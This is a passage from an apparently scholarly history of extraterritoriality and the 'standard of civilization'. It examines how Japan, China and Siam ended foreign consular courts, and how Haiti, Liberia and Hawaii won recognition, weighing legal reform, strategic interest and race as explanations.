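Japan's government modernized the legal system in order to revise the treaties, according to *Consular Courts and Japan during the Early Meiji Era* (Fukushima, 1980). Drafting a code first required new legal vocabulary. When the interpreter Mitsukuri Rinshō translated the French civil code in the first years after 1868, Japanese had no settled terms even for a legal right or a constitution.

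Boissonade, whom the government had hired in 1873, drafted a penal code and a code of criminal procedure. Both took effect in 1882, though the government at first held back parts of the code of criminal procedure because they did not seem to suit Japanese conditions. German advisers then took over most of the work. Hermann Roesler finished a draft commercial code in 1884. Hermann Techow, who had come to advise on schools, drafted the code of civil procedure, and Otto Rudorff, a judge from Hanover, drafted the law on the organization of the courts. Both laws took effect in 1891. Techow's code followed the German code of 1877 so closely that a contemporary marveled that German civil procedure now applied from the Ryukyus to the edge of Kamchatka.

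Foreign advisers of every kind cost about 5 percent of the state budget. The Japanese kept the decisions for themselves and often put the same question to several advisers without telling them that others had been asked. In 1881, under public pressure, the government promised a constitution by 1890, and it kept the promise with one modeled on Prussia's.

Most of this served the purpose that the functional reading assigns to the standard. A foreign merchant who has to sue in Osaka needs published rules of procedure and a court that follows them. Other parts of the campaign are harder to justify this way. In 1887 the foreign minister, Inoue Kaoru, was promoting balls and garden parties at the Rokumeikan, a hall in Tokyo, to help win new treaties. He evidently believed that Western diplomats would judge Japan partly by such events. He may have been right, but they had no bearing on whether a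 Japanese judge would enforce a contract.

Some of the Europeans the Japanese consulted doubted that reform could succeed. The Prussian jurist Rudolf von Gneist told Itō's delegation that without a certain level of culture behind it, a constitution was only "an elaborately embellished piece of paper". The English philosopher Herbert Spencer, famous for wanting less government and more individual rights, advised his Japanese friends to leave political power with the heads of families, and according to Shahabuddin he hoped nobody would notice the double standard. Both of Tzouvala's logics are visible here. The powers told Japan that it would become an equal if it adopted Western laws, while men the Japanese admired told them that such laws might not work for people like them.

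### The treaty of July 16, 1894

By the early 1890s, Japanese opposition parties wanted the government to denounce the unequal treaties. The government kept negotiating, and on July 16, 1894, Britain signed a new treaty under which it would give up its consular courts in five years. The other powers signed similar treaties within about a year, and people began calling the treaties "certificates of civilization". The foreign courts closed in 1899. Foreign control over Japan's tariff lasted another twelve years, according to Shahabuddin.

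The five-year delay before the consular courts closed fits either reading, and it gave Japan time to finish its codes. Roesler's commercial code had been caught up in a dispute over the new codes after it was promulgated, and a civil code came fully into force only in 1898, the year before the consuls handed over their cases. But Japan's tariff rates had nothing to do with the quality of its judges. Japan gained control of its tariffs only twelve years after the consular courts closed, which suggests that the powers kept the low duties because they were profitable.

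### Two lawyers and a war

Japan declared war on China over Korea on August 1, 1894, sixteen days after the treaty. The emperor's edict promised that Japan would observe international law. Lai argues that the government had little choice, because a defeat or a scandal could have led the powers to conclude that Japan was not civilized and to cancel the new treaties. Nobody can know whether Britain would have done so, but the government had good reason to worry, since it had waited decades for the treaty and the foreign courts would not close for another five years.

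Two international lawyers went with the forces, Ariga Nagao as legal counselor to the Second Army and Takahashi Sakue as counselor to the navy. Both then published books for European readers, Ariga's in French in 1896 and Takahashi's in English in 1899 with an introduction by Westlake. The books listed orders, incidents and rules, with little theory. According to Ariga, the army treated wounded prisoners, paid for the property it requisitioned, buried Chinese soldiers decently and worked to keep cholera and smallpox out of the territory it occupied. Takahashi wrote that Japan had refused to use privateers, which are private ships licensed to attack enemy trade, and had released many thousands of soldiers who surrendered at Weihaiwei. Both contrasted this conduct with that of Chinese troops who had killed and dismembered prisoners.

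These were official advocates for the armed forces they praised. Zachmann says that Japan had them publish the books to show that its conduct of the war had been absolutely correct. Even so, some of the Chinese abuses they described were real, and China had not joined the Geneva Convention on the wounded. But Takahashi also complained that China had killed Japanese noncombatants who were, by Lai's account, spies.

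China had nobody who could answer Takahashi's and Ariga's books with similar works. It had no law schools, and Martin, who taught international law at its college for Western languages, had his doctorate in theology. When the reformer Zheng Guanying received an American journalist's letter about Japanese killings, he published a pamphlet in Chinese with twelve drawings. No copy of it seems to survive, while Takahashi's and Ariga's books are still in university libraries.

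### Port Arthur

Those killings took place at Port Arthur, a fortified harbor in northeast China that the Second Army captured on November 21, 1894. Western journalists got the story past the army's censors, and Japan's ministers in six Western capitals sent worried telegrams home. The government denied or explained what it could and bribed newspapers.

Takahashi said he had watched the battle from a warship outside the harbor and visited the town soon afterwards. He denied a report that the Japanese had attacked more than ten junks full of refugees, but conceded that stray bullets had killed a very few civilians. Ariga admitted more. He had seen about two thousand bodies in the streets and judged that about five hundred were noncombatants, almost none of them women or children. He also wrote that the army commander's legal excuses for what had happened were untenable in international law.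 Lai thinks this candor made his low figures easier to believe.

Thomas Erskine Holland, professor of international law at Oxford, had already judged Japan's conduct in a lecture soon after the war. He was willing to excuse the Japanese for shooting men who carried rifles but wore no uniform, since there was "recent European precedent" for it. He did not excuse the rest. He said that for four days after the first day, the Japanese massacred noncombatants, including women and children, in cold blood while European attachés and reporters looked on. He repeated a report that only thirty-six Chinese were left alive in the town, spared to bury the others, each with a slip of paper in his cap with the message that he was not to be killed. Ariga mentions slips with the same message, but as proof that the army took care to protect civilians.

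Holland called this behavior "detestable". He nevertheless concluded that Japan, apart from Port Arthur, had kept the laws of war "in a manner worthy of the most civilized nations of Western Europe", and that China had given no sign of accepting those laws. The Japanese government had his lecture translated and gave copies to its officers.

There is a case for Holland's ranking. The Japanese had found the mutilated remains of their comrades on the town gate, although he did not think that this excused four days of murder. An army that has rules and breaks them badly once is also different from an army that has adopted none. But Holland also showed an Asian state the kind of indulgence that Britain had shown over Lincoln's military arrests. The racial reading does not predict this, and the functional reading does not easily predict it either, because killing captives is one of the most direct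 failures of reciprocity a state can commit. Holland also praised Japan's treatment of neutrals, who were mostly Westerners, whereas the people killed at Port Arthur were Chinese. His lecture does not settle whether he would have been as forgiving if the victims had been British.

### Codes, cannon or Britain's interest

Britain signed the treaty giving up its courts in Japan in 1894, the month before Japan's war with China began, so Japan's victory cannot explain Britain's decision. Nor could British ministers have been relying on an expected victory, since Zachmann notes that the outcome surprised Western opinion. Yet the Japanese art scholar Okakura Kakuzō wrote in 1905 that Europe had refused to give up its courts until the war revealed Japan's military strength. Shahabuddin likewise concludes that the powers agreed to renegotiate only after Japan had defeated China, although he himself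 dates the British treaty to the month before the war. Victory may have hurried the other governments, which signed while Japan was winning or after it had won. But most of them would have found it awkward to hold out alone once Britain, long the most stubborn, had given way.

Military power could still have mattered in a weaker sense. Japan had a modern navy and had used force against its neighbors since 1874, so Britain could take it seriously as a power before it fought a major war. This explanation overlaps with one based on Britain's own interests. Zachmann attributes the treaty of 1894 to a shifting balance of power, and Shahabuddin says that Britain wanted to keep Russia from expanding in East Asia. A friendly Japan would help with that, and the two countries became formal allies in 1902.

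If strategy had been enough, though, the Ottomans should have been free of consular courts in 1856, when Britain had just fought a war to keep Russia away from them. They had also drafted codes, if less complete ones, and their treaties were older and harder to undo. By 1894 Japan had both a navy that made it a useful ally and working codes in most of the fields that mattered to foreigners. Western governments had set their conditions in 1872, and Japan met most of them between 1882 and 1891. Britain signed the treaty ending its consular courts in Japan about three years later, a reasonable delay for diplomacy.

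Most plausibly, the codes made the concession possible and British interest decided when it came. Without the codes, a British minister would have had to tell merchants in Yokohama that their property now depended on courts with no published procedure. But if Britain had not wanted Japan's friendship, he could have found fault with the codes for another decade, as the powers did with Turkey's. This partly supports the functional reading, since reform was probably necessary in Japan's case, but it is much less clear that reform would have been enough.

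Japan's case also refutes the strictest version of the racial reading, in which descent was an absolute bar to full recognition. Lorimer had put the question of Japan's full recognition twenty years off, but Britain agreed to give up its courts there eleven years later.

### What Japanese critics made of it

Some Japanese disputed that the foreign courts were better than their own. In 1876 Baba Tatsui, who had just spent two years studying English law in London, published a booklet there arguing that British consuls had an interest in protecting their countrymen rather than convicting them. The jurist Tsurutaro Senga made a more systematic case in a book on consular jurisdiction published in Berlin in 1897, which Sokolowski draws on. Senga argued that a consul took instructions from his government, so he was not an independent judge and might put his country's foreign policy ahead of the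 law. The language barrier made oral hearings nearly worthless for a Japanese plaintiff, who had to appeal to a court on the other side of the world if he lost. Like Ali Pasha in 1856, Senga held the consular courts to Europe's own standard.

Zachmann reports that most of the disputed judgments from the 1880s do not show bias against the Japanese party, despite what the Japanese public believed. Senga's criticism therefore applies more to the design of the courts than to their verdicts. It is still a strong criticism, because Europeans had objected to the design of Japanese courts.

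Other critics went beyond the courts. In 1884 the journalist Hinohara Shōzō wrote that if Turkey changed everything from its laws to its clothing into the European style, nobody would still consider it Oriental. He accepted Europe's claim that a country could acquire civilization. Events after the war made this harder to believe. In 1895 Russia, France and Germany forced Japan to return Port Arthur to China, citing peace in East Asia, and within three years Russia had taken the harbor itself. The journalist Kuga Katsunan wrote in 1898 that Europeans called themselves civilized, shut others out for their race or national customs, and then looked for a pretext to take their property and territory. The Port Arthur case supports his claim about pretext better than his claim about race, since Russia took the harbor from China after denying it to Japan on grounds that it then ignored.

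Okakura complained in *The Book of Tea* (1906) that Westerners had thought Japan barbarous while it practiced the gentle arts of peace, and called it civilized once it began "wholesale slaughter on Manchurian battlefields". Yet many Japanese were proud that war had won their country this recognition. The journalist Tokutomi Sohō took the victory over China as proof that the white man had no monopoly on civilization, and wanted Japan to rule its neighbors in the name of civilization.

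Full membership was narrower than these men had hoped. Japan lost a case at the new Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague over whether it could tax foreigners' houses in Yokohama. Zachmann finds the ruling defensible, but it convinced much of the Japanese public that the law still favoured the other side. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, Japan sat among the great powers and proposed a clause on racial equality for the Covenant of the League of Nations, but the British dominions, especially Australia, defeated it.

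## China and Siam: why foreign courts ended when they did

In Japan, the new legal codes and Britain's wish for an ally came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much effect either would have had alone. The two are easier to separate in China and Siam. Britain and the United States gave up their courts in China in 1943, during a world war and seventeen years after an international commission had found the Chinese justice system inadequate. They gave up their last powers over Siamese courts in 1937, two years after Siam finished its codes, although Siam had not defeated another power.

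### Britain's promise of 1902

On September 5, 1902, Britain and China signed a commercial treaty in Shanghai. China had little choice about negotiating. A year earlier, after foreign armies put down the anti-foreign Boxer Uprising in north China, it had agreed to discuss any changes to its commercial treaties that the foreign governments thought useful. But the treaty, printed in the British government's *Treaty Series* as *Treaty between the United Kingdom and China Respecting Commercial Relations* (1903), also contained something China wanted. In Article XII, Britain promised to help China bring its judicial system into line with those of Western nations, and to give up extraterritoriality once it was satisfied that China's laws, their administration and "other considerations" warranted this. The United States and Japan made similar promises in 1903.

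No British government had come closer to writing the functional reading into a treaty. The article mentioned laws and how officials applied them, and left out religion, customs and race. But Britain alone would decide whether it was satisfied. The article set no date and named no laws that China had to pass, and "other considerations" could cover almost anything.

Elsewhere in the treaty, Britain was willing to rely on Chinese courts. Under Article IV, a Chinese investor who bought shares in a British company accepted its charter as British courts interpreted it, and Chinese courts had to enforce the charter against him. This required less confidence in Chinese courts than letting them decide a case from the beginning, but Britain evidently thought a Chinese judge could handle a dispute about company shares if the defendant was Chinese.

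### Low tariffs and one-sided privileges

The treaties with China also governed trade, often in ways that had little to do with safety. The Treaty of Nanjing required only that China publish a fair and regular tariff. According to Willoughby, an American political scientist who had advised the Chinese government, the actual rates came in a Chinese declaration of June 1843 (*Foreign Rights and Interests in China*, 1927). The treaties eventually limited China's duty on foreign imports to 5 percent of their value.

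A published tariff is useful because it protects merchants from officials who invent new charges every season. A cap on rates that China could not raise without foreign consent gave merchants no further protection, but it made their goods cheaper to sell.

A supplementary treaty of October 1843 gave Britain a most-favored-nation clause, and Willoughby notes that China received nothing in return. When Japan defeated China in 1895, it obtained the right for its subjects to open factories in the treaty ports, the cities where foreigners could live and trade. Every other power with a most-favored-nation clause immediately gained the same right without having fought.

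The treaty of 1902 would have extended foreign control over Chinese taxation. China was to abolish likin, a tax on goods moving through the country. In return it could add a surtax to its import duty, bringing the total to at most 12.5 percent. Foreign members of the customs service would supervise several internal taxes in every province, and a British officer would help investigate complaints against Chinese tax collectors. China would also have to levy a 10 percent excise on all machine-made yarn and cloth produced on its territory, even in Chinese-owned mills. This would have removed most of the advantage that the surtax on imported cloth gave those mills. The excise would have helped manufacturers in Britain, who did not need consular protection because they were outside the reach of Chinese judges.

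The tax provisions could take effect only if every power with most-favored-nation rights accepted them, and Willoughby wrote in 1927 that many parts of the treaty had never come into force. He blamed the other powers for withholding consent, and China for not carrying out the reforms. Most-favored-nation clauses held the system together because they gave each power a reason to wait for the rest. If one gave up a privilege alone, its merchants would pay more than their rivals.

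The tariff limits probably made legal reform harder as well. After its defeats in 1895 and 1901, China owed large indemnities and had pledged its customs and salt revenue to pay them and its loans. It could not raise import duties to make up the loss. In 1926 foreign commissioners told China to provide adequate money for its courts and prisons, although their governments had limited one of its main sources of revenue for more than eighty years.

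Greed does not fully explain the treaties, however, because Britain and the United States seem to have valued their courts in China for more than the profit on cheap imports. They accepted China's right to set its own tariff in 1928, fifteen years before they gave up the courts. Japan, by contrast, gained control of its tariff twelve years after its foreign courts closed.

### The commission of 1926

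China asked the Paris Peace Conference of 1919 to agree that extraterritoriality would end once China had put five codes into force and opened modern courts wherever foreigners lived. China expected to meet both conditions by the end of 1924, but the conference took no action.

The jurist Wang Chonghui tried again in 1921 at the Washington Conference, where the main naval powers discussed disarmament and East Asia. He asked for a fixed end date and a plan for reaching it in stages, rather than immediate abolition. He said that in the nearly twenty years since Britain's promise, China had prepared all five codes, though the civil code was still under revision, and that since 1910 it had been setting up courts with trained judges. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, answered that the powers had already conceded the principle and that only the facts remained in question. The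 conference agreed to send a commission to establish those facts, whereas the Ottomans never got the conference on the subject that they had been promised in 1856.

The commission should have met by May 1922 but did not assemble in Beijing until January 12, 1926. China asked for the first postponement so that it could translate its codes and gather statistics. Willoughby attributes the later delays to other governments, France above all. The Chinese minister in Washington, Alfred Sze, said that France had made its consent depend on the "gold franc" question, a dispute over the currency in which China should pay what it owed. Sze represented one side of that dispute, but if he was right, France was holding up the inspection of Chinese courts to collect a debt.

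Thirteen countries had a seat: the United States, Belgium, the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Denmark, Peru, Spain, Sweden and China. All except China held extraterritorial rights in China. Around that time, Britain had 26 courts there, and the United States and France had 18 each. Japan, which had ended foreign courts on its own soil only in 1899, now helped decide whether China was ready to do the same.

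The commission held 21 sessions and finished in September with a unanimous report. It found that China had made considerable progress with its codes, modern courts and prisons. But it also found that many subjects still had no definite law, the courts were far from efficient, and military officers disregarded people's civil rights. Many supposed laws were only orders from the president or the ministry of justice, who could change them at any time. The complaint about military officers was serious because China was then divided among rival generals, and a judge could do little for foreigners or anyone else if the local commander ignored his rulings.

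The commission recommended that China:

- protect its judges from interference by civil and military officials;
- complete its civil, commercial and criminal codes, and pass laws on banking, bankruptcy, patents, the expropriation of land and notaries;
- adopt a uniform procedure for making and repealing laws;
- replace magistrates' courts and old-style prisons with modern ones, and pay for them properly.

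The commission thought the powers would be justified in giving up their courts once China had reasonably complied. They could begin doing so in stages after China had carried out the main items.

This is some of the best evidence for the functional reading. The people who examined the courts listed their defects, and fixing almost all of them would help anyone who had to sue or defend himself in China. They did not ask China to change its religion or marriage customs. They also criticized the foreign powers, saying that Chinese courts should try Chinese defendants without a foreign official watching, that foreigners should pay Chinese taxes that their governments recognized, and that some powers should stop extending their protection to Chinese-owned businesses.

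The foreign courts might not have passed such an inspection themselves. The commission's first recommendation was that judges be independent of the executive, and consuls were not, as Senga had complained in Japan. Turan Kayaoglu's *Legal Imperialism* (2010) describes the case of Henry Demenil, an American who killed a Tibetan Buddhist lama while passing through a village in Yunnan. The United States court in Shanghai acquitted him in 1907. The judge drew on Demenil's own diary, which described the killing as unintentional, and attributed Demenil's nervous condition partly to "the rarefied mountain air of the locality". The verdict may have been right, but if a Chinese court had acquitted a man who had killed an American on the evidence of his own diary, critics could have cited the case as proof that Chinese justice was inadequate.

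Wang signed the report with a note that he did not endorse every statement in its first three parts. In 1929 the Nationalist government, which had brought most of the country under its rule the year before, asked the United States to end extraterritoriality. The United States refused in a reply reprinted in the 1936 *Directory and Chronicle*, citing the report and pointing out that China had been one of the thirteen countries on the commission. China answered that its political and judicial systems had changed greatly since then, and that it was unfair to judge it by the report of 1926. Both sides had a point. The new government had been in power only a short time, but a second inspection was the obvious way to settle the question, and the powers did not send one.

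### The end in 1943

Britain moved some way toward giving up its courts before the war. In June 1931 British and Chinese negotiators initialed a draft treaty that would have ended most of Britain's jurisdiction, with a ten-year exception for Shanghai. That September Japan invaded Manchuria, and the talks stopped. Japan began a full-scale invasion of China in 1937.

In July 1940 Winston Churchill told Parliament that Britain intended to give up its extraterritorial rights in China once peace came. In April 1942 the British government still wanted to wait. The American government had also hesitated, but by the autumn it was pressing for immediate negotiations, partly because it feared that a victorious China would demand more. Both countries signed treaties with China giving up these rights on January 11, 1943. The British treaty took effect that May.

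Britain gave up its rights in Shanghai, Tianjin, Guangzhou and Xiamen, the port where Chinese people had handed William Smith to the consul in 1854. Japan occupied all four cities, so Britain had no working courts there to close. But Britain would not give up territory it considered valuable. When Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader, asked for the New Territories, the part of Hong Kong that Britain held on lease, Churchill refused, and China signed the treaty without them.

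The commission had objected in 1926 that soldiers interfered with the courts. Nobody could have established in 1942 that this had stopped, since China was fighting for survival and had lost most of its large coastal cities. The new codes probably made the decision easier to defend, but they already existed when Britain wanted to wait for peace. After 1940, China became more valuable as an ally, and giving up the foreign courts now meant losing very little.

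Other powers gave up their courts earlier, under other pressures. China canceled the privileges of Germany and Austria-Hungary when it declared war on them in 1917, and Germany accepted the loss in a treaty of 1921. The Soviet Union renounced Russia's privileges in 1924. Germans therefore had to appear before Chinese judges while British and American officials considered those judges unfit to try their own citizens. If the quality of Chinese courts had decided when foreign courts ended, these dates should have been closer together.

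### Siam's codes and treaties

Siam had accepted British consular jurisdiction in 1855, in a treaty that also limited its import duties to 3 percent. Like Japan, it hired foreign legal advisers and began to write codes, starting with a penal code in 1908. The next year Britain agreed to transfer its subjects to Siamese courts, with safeguards that included European legal advisers in cases involving Europeans. Britain evidently no longer thought Siamese courts too dangerous for its subjects, but in return Siam gave up its rights over four Malay states in the same treaty, and they came under British protection.

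Siam joined the Allies in the First World War and sent a small force to France. In 1920 the United States became the first major Western power to give up its consular courts there without asking for land. As a limited safeguard, American diplomats and consuls could still remove a case against an American from any Siamese court except the supreme court, until five years after Siam had put all its codes into force. The United States also accepted Siam's right to set its own tariff, provided that the other powers did so without demanding compensation.

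Francis Sayre, an American law professor who was advising the Siamese government, then toured the European capitals to negotiate similar treaties. France and Britain signed theirs in 1925. Britain, still concerned with trade, got Siam to cap its duties on cotton goods, machinery, iron and steel at 5 percent for ten years.

Siam completed its codes in 1935. It then gave notice that it was ending the old treaties, and in 1937 it signed new ones that ended the powers foreign states still had over its courts, about three years before the safeguards would have expired.

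The American treaty of 1920 came close to the remedy that the functional reading predicts. Siamese judges heard ordinary cases, a foreign official could step in if something went wrong, and everyone knew which codes Siam had to finish. The following year, Wang asked for a fixed date and gradual steps for China, but got a commission instead. China's disorder may explain part of the difference, since Siam had one government that controlled its territory. The size of the foreign stake probably explains as much. American trade with Siam was small, while thousands of foreigners in Shanghai had built their businesses around their own courts and taxes.

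Siam shows that an Asian country could get rid of foreign courts without winning a war. But its reforms took about thirty years, and it had to cede land along the way.

### The dates compared

Kayaoglu's table of British extraterritoriality gives the dates for these countries. His date for Egypt, 1914, is the year Britain made the country a protectorate, but foreign jurisdiction as a whole lasted longer there. A conference at Montreux abolished the capitulations in 1937, and the Mixed Courts, in which foreign and Egyptian judges heard disputes between people of different nationalities, closed in 1949.

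| Country | End of foreign courts | State of legal reform | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1899, under a treaty of 1894 | Most major codes complete by 1894 | Britain wanted a friend against Russia |
| Turkey | 1923 | Many codes on European models, but the Swiss-based civil code came in 1926 | Turkey had just defeated Greece |
| Siam | 1937 | Codes complete in 1935 | No military victory; territory ceded in 1909 |
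| China | 1943 for Britain and the United States | Main codes in force, but much of the country under occupation | Wartime alliance against Japan |
| Egypt | 1914 in Kayaoglu's table; 1937 for the capitulations; 1949 for the Mixed Courts | Mixed Courts had applied codes on French models since the 1870s | British protectorate in 1914; alliance with Britain in 1936 |

Kayaoglu's table lists sixteen countries where Britain had extraterritorial rights. In eleven of them, the rights ended because a foreign power occupied the country or made it a protectorate, as France did in Algeria and Japan did in Korea. Only Japan, Turkey, Iran, Siam and China negotiated an end to these rights.

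### State building, power and race

Kayaoglu explains the negotiated endings by the growth of state legal institutions. *The Extension of Westphalian Sovereignty* (2007) compares Japan with China and concludes that Western decisions to keep or abolish foreign courts depended on whether the state had established its own legal system, not on power or culture. *Schattenboxen* (Berchtold 2011), a review of Kayaoglu's later book, lists the three reforms he has in mind: legal codes, courts that cover the whole territory, and a hierarchy of courts. These would have made property more secure, lowered the cost of trade, and shown foreign governments that someone was answerable for the law.

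Japan fits Kayaoglu's theory best, as Berchtold says. Siam fits nearly as well, and it is a useful check because Kayaoglu did not choose it as one of his three main cases. The long wait in China also fits in part, since the Chinese state did not control its own territory for much of the period. It is harder for the theory to explain why the foreign courts there ended in 1943. Kayaoglu argues that the reforms of 1927 to 1937 had won the confidence of Britain and the United States. Berchtold answers that by 1943 China was struggling to survive, and notes that Kayaoglu concedes a strategic motive. Turkey is also hard to explain, because it reformed its courts most thoroughly just after the foreign ones had gone.

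Power is a weaker general explanation than one might expect. Kayaoglu points out that small countries such as Belgium, Greece and Switzerland had extraterritorial rights in the Ottoman Empire or China. In 1905 a bomb meant for the Ottoman sultan missed him and killed 26 people. Charles Joris, a Belgian, confessed to preparing and placing it, and an Ottoman court sentenced him to death. Belgium insisted that only its consul could try him, and the Ottomans eventually released him. Belgium alone could not have forced his release, but it was claiming a right that the stronger Western states also claimed.

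Strategic interest better explains particular dates. Germany gave up its privileges in Turkey to please an ally, and the Soviet Union gave up Russia's in China while competing with Britain and Japan for influence there. Governments under pressure could decide quickly that local courts were good enough. Both cases count against Kayaoglu's claim that extraterritoriality never became a tool of competition among the European imperial powers, though those powers did present a united front at Washington and Lausanne. Strategy explains Siam's final treaties less easily, since none of the powers badly needed its help in 1937.

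Race and culture had their strongest effect earlier, in determining which countries had foreign courts imposed on them. The dates when these courts ended refute the idea that Asian descent permanently barred a country from ending them, but they cover only countries that had such courts. Kayaoglu notes that Western states never imposed them on the weaker European states or on Latin America. Foreigners in mid-nineteenth-century Uruguay complained of injustice and lawlessness, much as they did in Asia, and asked for consular jurisdiction. They got only a short-lived commission in 1857, with one British member, one French member and two Uruguayans, to consider their claims. Uruguay's government was weak and its courts were poor, but its elite was Christian and of European descent, and its law came from Spain.

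Disorder in Uruguay led to a claims commission, while disorder in China led to a century of foreign courts. A defender of the functional reading could say that Europeans understood Spanish law and did not understand Chinese law. This is a reasonable ground for some caution, but it does not explain the difference. Quality of justice seems to have mattered mostly for countries whose legal systems Europeans had already called into question. Peru, which had never had to accept consular courts, sat on the commission that decided whether China still needed them.

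## Haiti, Liberia, Hawaii and Ethiopia: recognized states under non-European rule

Haiti, Liberia, Hawaii and Ethiopia all won formal recognition under non-European rulers, so descent was no absolute bar, as with Japan. France recognized Haiti in 1825, Britain and France recognized Hawaii in 1843, and Britain recognized Liberia in 1848. Italy acknowledged Ethiopia's independence in 1896, after losing a war to it. But the United States later annexed Hawaii and occupied Haiti, and Italy conquered Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936.

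### Haiti's indemnity

Haiti had been Saint-Domingue, a French colony where enslaved Africans produced much of the world's sugar. They revolted in 1791, and two years later the French authorities proclaimed their freedom to rally them against British and Spanish invaders. Bonaparte then sent an army to restore slavery, but it lost, and Haiti declared independence on January 1, 1804. No other power opened diplomatic relations with Haiti, though some traded with it, according to the French national library's *Haiti's independence debt. The slave as a unit of account (1794-1922)*.

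Other governments could say that Haiti was still a French colony in revolt. The American senator Charles Sumner later argued that every objection to recognition ended when France gave up its claim. But Britain and the United States recognized several of Spain's rebel colonies in the 1820s without waiting for Spain to do so.

In an ordinance of April 17, 1825, King Charles X of France granted Haiti's inhabitants full independence on certain conditions. Haiti had to open its ports to all nations and charge French ships half the duty that others paid. Its inhabitants had to pay 150 million francs in five yearly installments to compensate the former colonists. A French squadron with 500 guns arrived in July and threatened to blockade the ports, and President Jean-Pierre Boyer accepted the terms.

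Charles X's ordinance asked Haiti for money and lower duties. It contained nothing about Haiti's courts, its reliability as a treaty partner or the safety of foreigners. Nor did it challenge Haiti's ban on white people owning property, though the ban gave France an obvious complaint of that kind.

The indemnity was at least ten times the Haitian state's yearly revenue. To pay the first installment, Haiti borrowed 30 million francs in France at 6 percent, but received only 24 million after commissions. It then defaulted on both the indemnity and the loan for a decade. Lewis (2022), in *A Commercial (Neo)Colony*, describes the original sum as unpayable from the start. In 1838 France recognized Haiti again, this time without conditions, and cut the indemnity to 90 million francs, but the debt still took half of the state's revenue for the next six years. Haiti cleared the indemnity in 1878 with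 another loan, which it finished repaying in 1921–22, during the American occupation of 1915–1934.

France also made its recognition of each new Haitian government depend on the payments. Westlake wrote that when a state defaulted, other governments usually left their own bondholders to bear the loss. Haiti owed the indemnity to France itself, so France had better grounds to insist on payment, but it had obtained that obligation by sending a fleet.

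The French also charged Haiti for the people who had been enslaved there. In 1814 President Alexandre Pétion had offered to compensate the colonists for land and buildings but not for slaves, because France itself had freed them. Brière, a scholar of French studies, explains that Pétion hoped to weaken the planters' campaign for a military expedition. The commission that Charles X appointed in 1825 ignored Pétion's distinction. A planter without papers for his estate could base his claim on the number of people he had owned, valued at 2,000 to 4,500 francs each, and receive a tenth of the total.

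Brazil, whose emperor was the son of the Portuguese king, also agreed to pay for recognition that year. It promised Portugal two million pounds, or about 50 million francs, and had several times Haiti's population. The comparison suggests that a European government would charge any former colony as much as it could get. It does not explain why Haitians had to pay for the loss of people whom France had legally freed thirty years before, a charge that carried the old racial order past recognition.

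### The American refusal

The United States did not recognize Haiti until 1862. In 1826, as the American republics prepared for a congress at Panama, Colombia's minister proposed discussing relations with Haiti there. One objection, reprinted in Minnesota State's *Objections to the Panama Congress*, was that every state should keep itself "perfectly free" to decide its future connections with a people outside the agreement. This argument did not depend on any judgment of Haiti's government, and a senator who never meant to recognize Haiti could have used it for decades.

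By the 1860s the refusal to recognize Haiti was costing Americans money. In April 1862 Sumner told the Senate that the United States kept diplomats in eighteen countries with which it traded less than with Haiti. Hawaii had about 70,000 people to Haiti's 600,000 and bought less than a third as much from the United States, but it had an American commissioner and several consuls. In 1850 Haiti was charging an additional 10 percent duty on ships from countries that did not recognize it. American courts also freed people who counterfeited Haitian money, reasoning that a country the government did not recognize could not have money.

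The refusal therefore hurt American merchants, and a wish for profit does not explain it. Slaveholders had their own interest in denying Haiti recognition. Joshua Leavitt, a New York abolitionist, asked after the Senate vote how the slave power could run a government "in amity with a nation of insurgent negro slaves".

In the Senate debate on recognizing Haiti and Liberia, Garrett Davis of Kentucky proposed sending a consul general to Haiti and a consul to Liberia instead of diplomats. Consuls had no claim to be received as representatives of their state. Davis objected that diplomats would establish "terms of mutual and equal reciprocity" between the United States and the two republics. A Black minister, he said, could demand the same reception as a white one, and could ask that his wife and daughters come to the President's entertainments. Davis also described the French court's reception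 of an envoy from the Haitian emperor Soulouque. Senators laughed when he said that the American minister there, asked for his opinion of the envoy, had replied that he was worth a thousand dollars, clothes included.

Willard Saulsbury of Delaware added that foreign ministers had the right to enter the Senate floor, and that part of the gallery was set aside for their families. He predicted that a Black family would be sitting there within a year, and wanted the country to know that he was not responsible.

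Davis's amendment would have let the consuls negotiate treaties of friendship and commerce, so he did not doubt that Haiti and Liberia could make worthwhile treaties. He opposed diplomatic relations because they would entitle both countries to equal treatment. Of the American arguments in the debate, his fits the racial reading most closely.

Sumner avoided the subject. He said he had made no appeal on account of color and was proposing the bill simply for the good of the United States. He also told Davis that the citizens of the two republics he had met were too refined and self-respecting to seek company where they were unwelcome. Even the bill's sponsor evidently thought trade figures would win votes more easily than a claim of equality.

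Davis lost by 30 votes to 8, and the Senate passed the bill by 32 to 7. In the House, *Speech of Hon. Charles J. Biddle, of Pennsylvania* supported a similar plan for consuls general, but the bill passed there too, by 86 to 37. Nobody claimed that Haiti had just reformed. The deciding factor was the change in the Senate's membership. Davis himself said that the slave states had always opposed the measure, and by 1862 most of their senators had left to join the Confederacy.

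### Liberia

If recognition depended on familiar laws and customs, Liberia should have been the easiest case for the United States. Free and formerly enslaved Black Americans had settled there with the help of an American colonization society. They spoke English, and when they declared independence in 1847 they adopted a constitution modeled on the American one. Britain recognized the republic and signed a commercial treaty with it the next year, but the United States did not recognize it until 1862.

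Trade does not explain the delay here either. Sumner told the Senate that Liberia had exported about $400,000 worth of goods in 1860, and that recent administrations had hidden these figures in the official tables under "Other Ports in Africa". He thought Britain's treaty had drawn some of this trade away from Americans. Henry Clay, a prominent politician and Kentucky slaveholder, wrote in 1851 that he had favored recognition for years, but the government did not act until the slave states had lost their hold on the Senate.

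Edward Blyden, Alexander Crummell and J. D. Johnson, Liberia's commissioners in Washington, thanked Sumner in 1862 for bringing their country "into brotherhood with the great Republic". Around 1930, the United States pressed for an international commission to investigate forced labor in Liberia. The investigation alarmed the emperor of Ethiopia, who feared similar accusations.

### Hawaii and the promise of 1843

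Hawaii's rulers first learned from warship captains what Europeans expected of them. In 1839 the French captain Laplace arrived with orders to stop the persecution of Catholics, and King Kamehameha III had to issue an edict of toleration, as University of Hawaiʻi at Mānoa's *Novemaba 28* recounts. In February 1843 a British officer, Lord George Paulet, made six demands, including land for the British consul, a new trial for a British captain and changes to the legal position of British subjects, according to the summary in Hawaii State Archives' *Correspondence*. The king answered that he could not comply, and he provisionally ceded the islands to Paulet in a document that survives in Papers Past's *Provisional Cession*.

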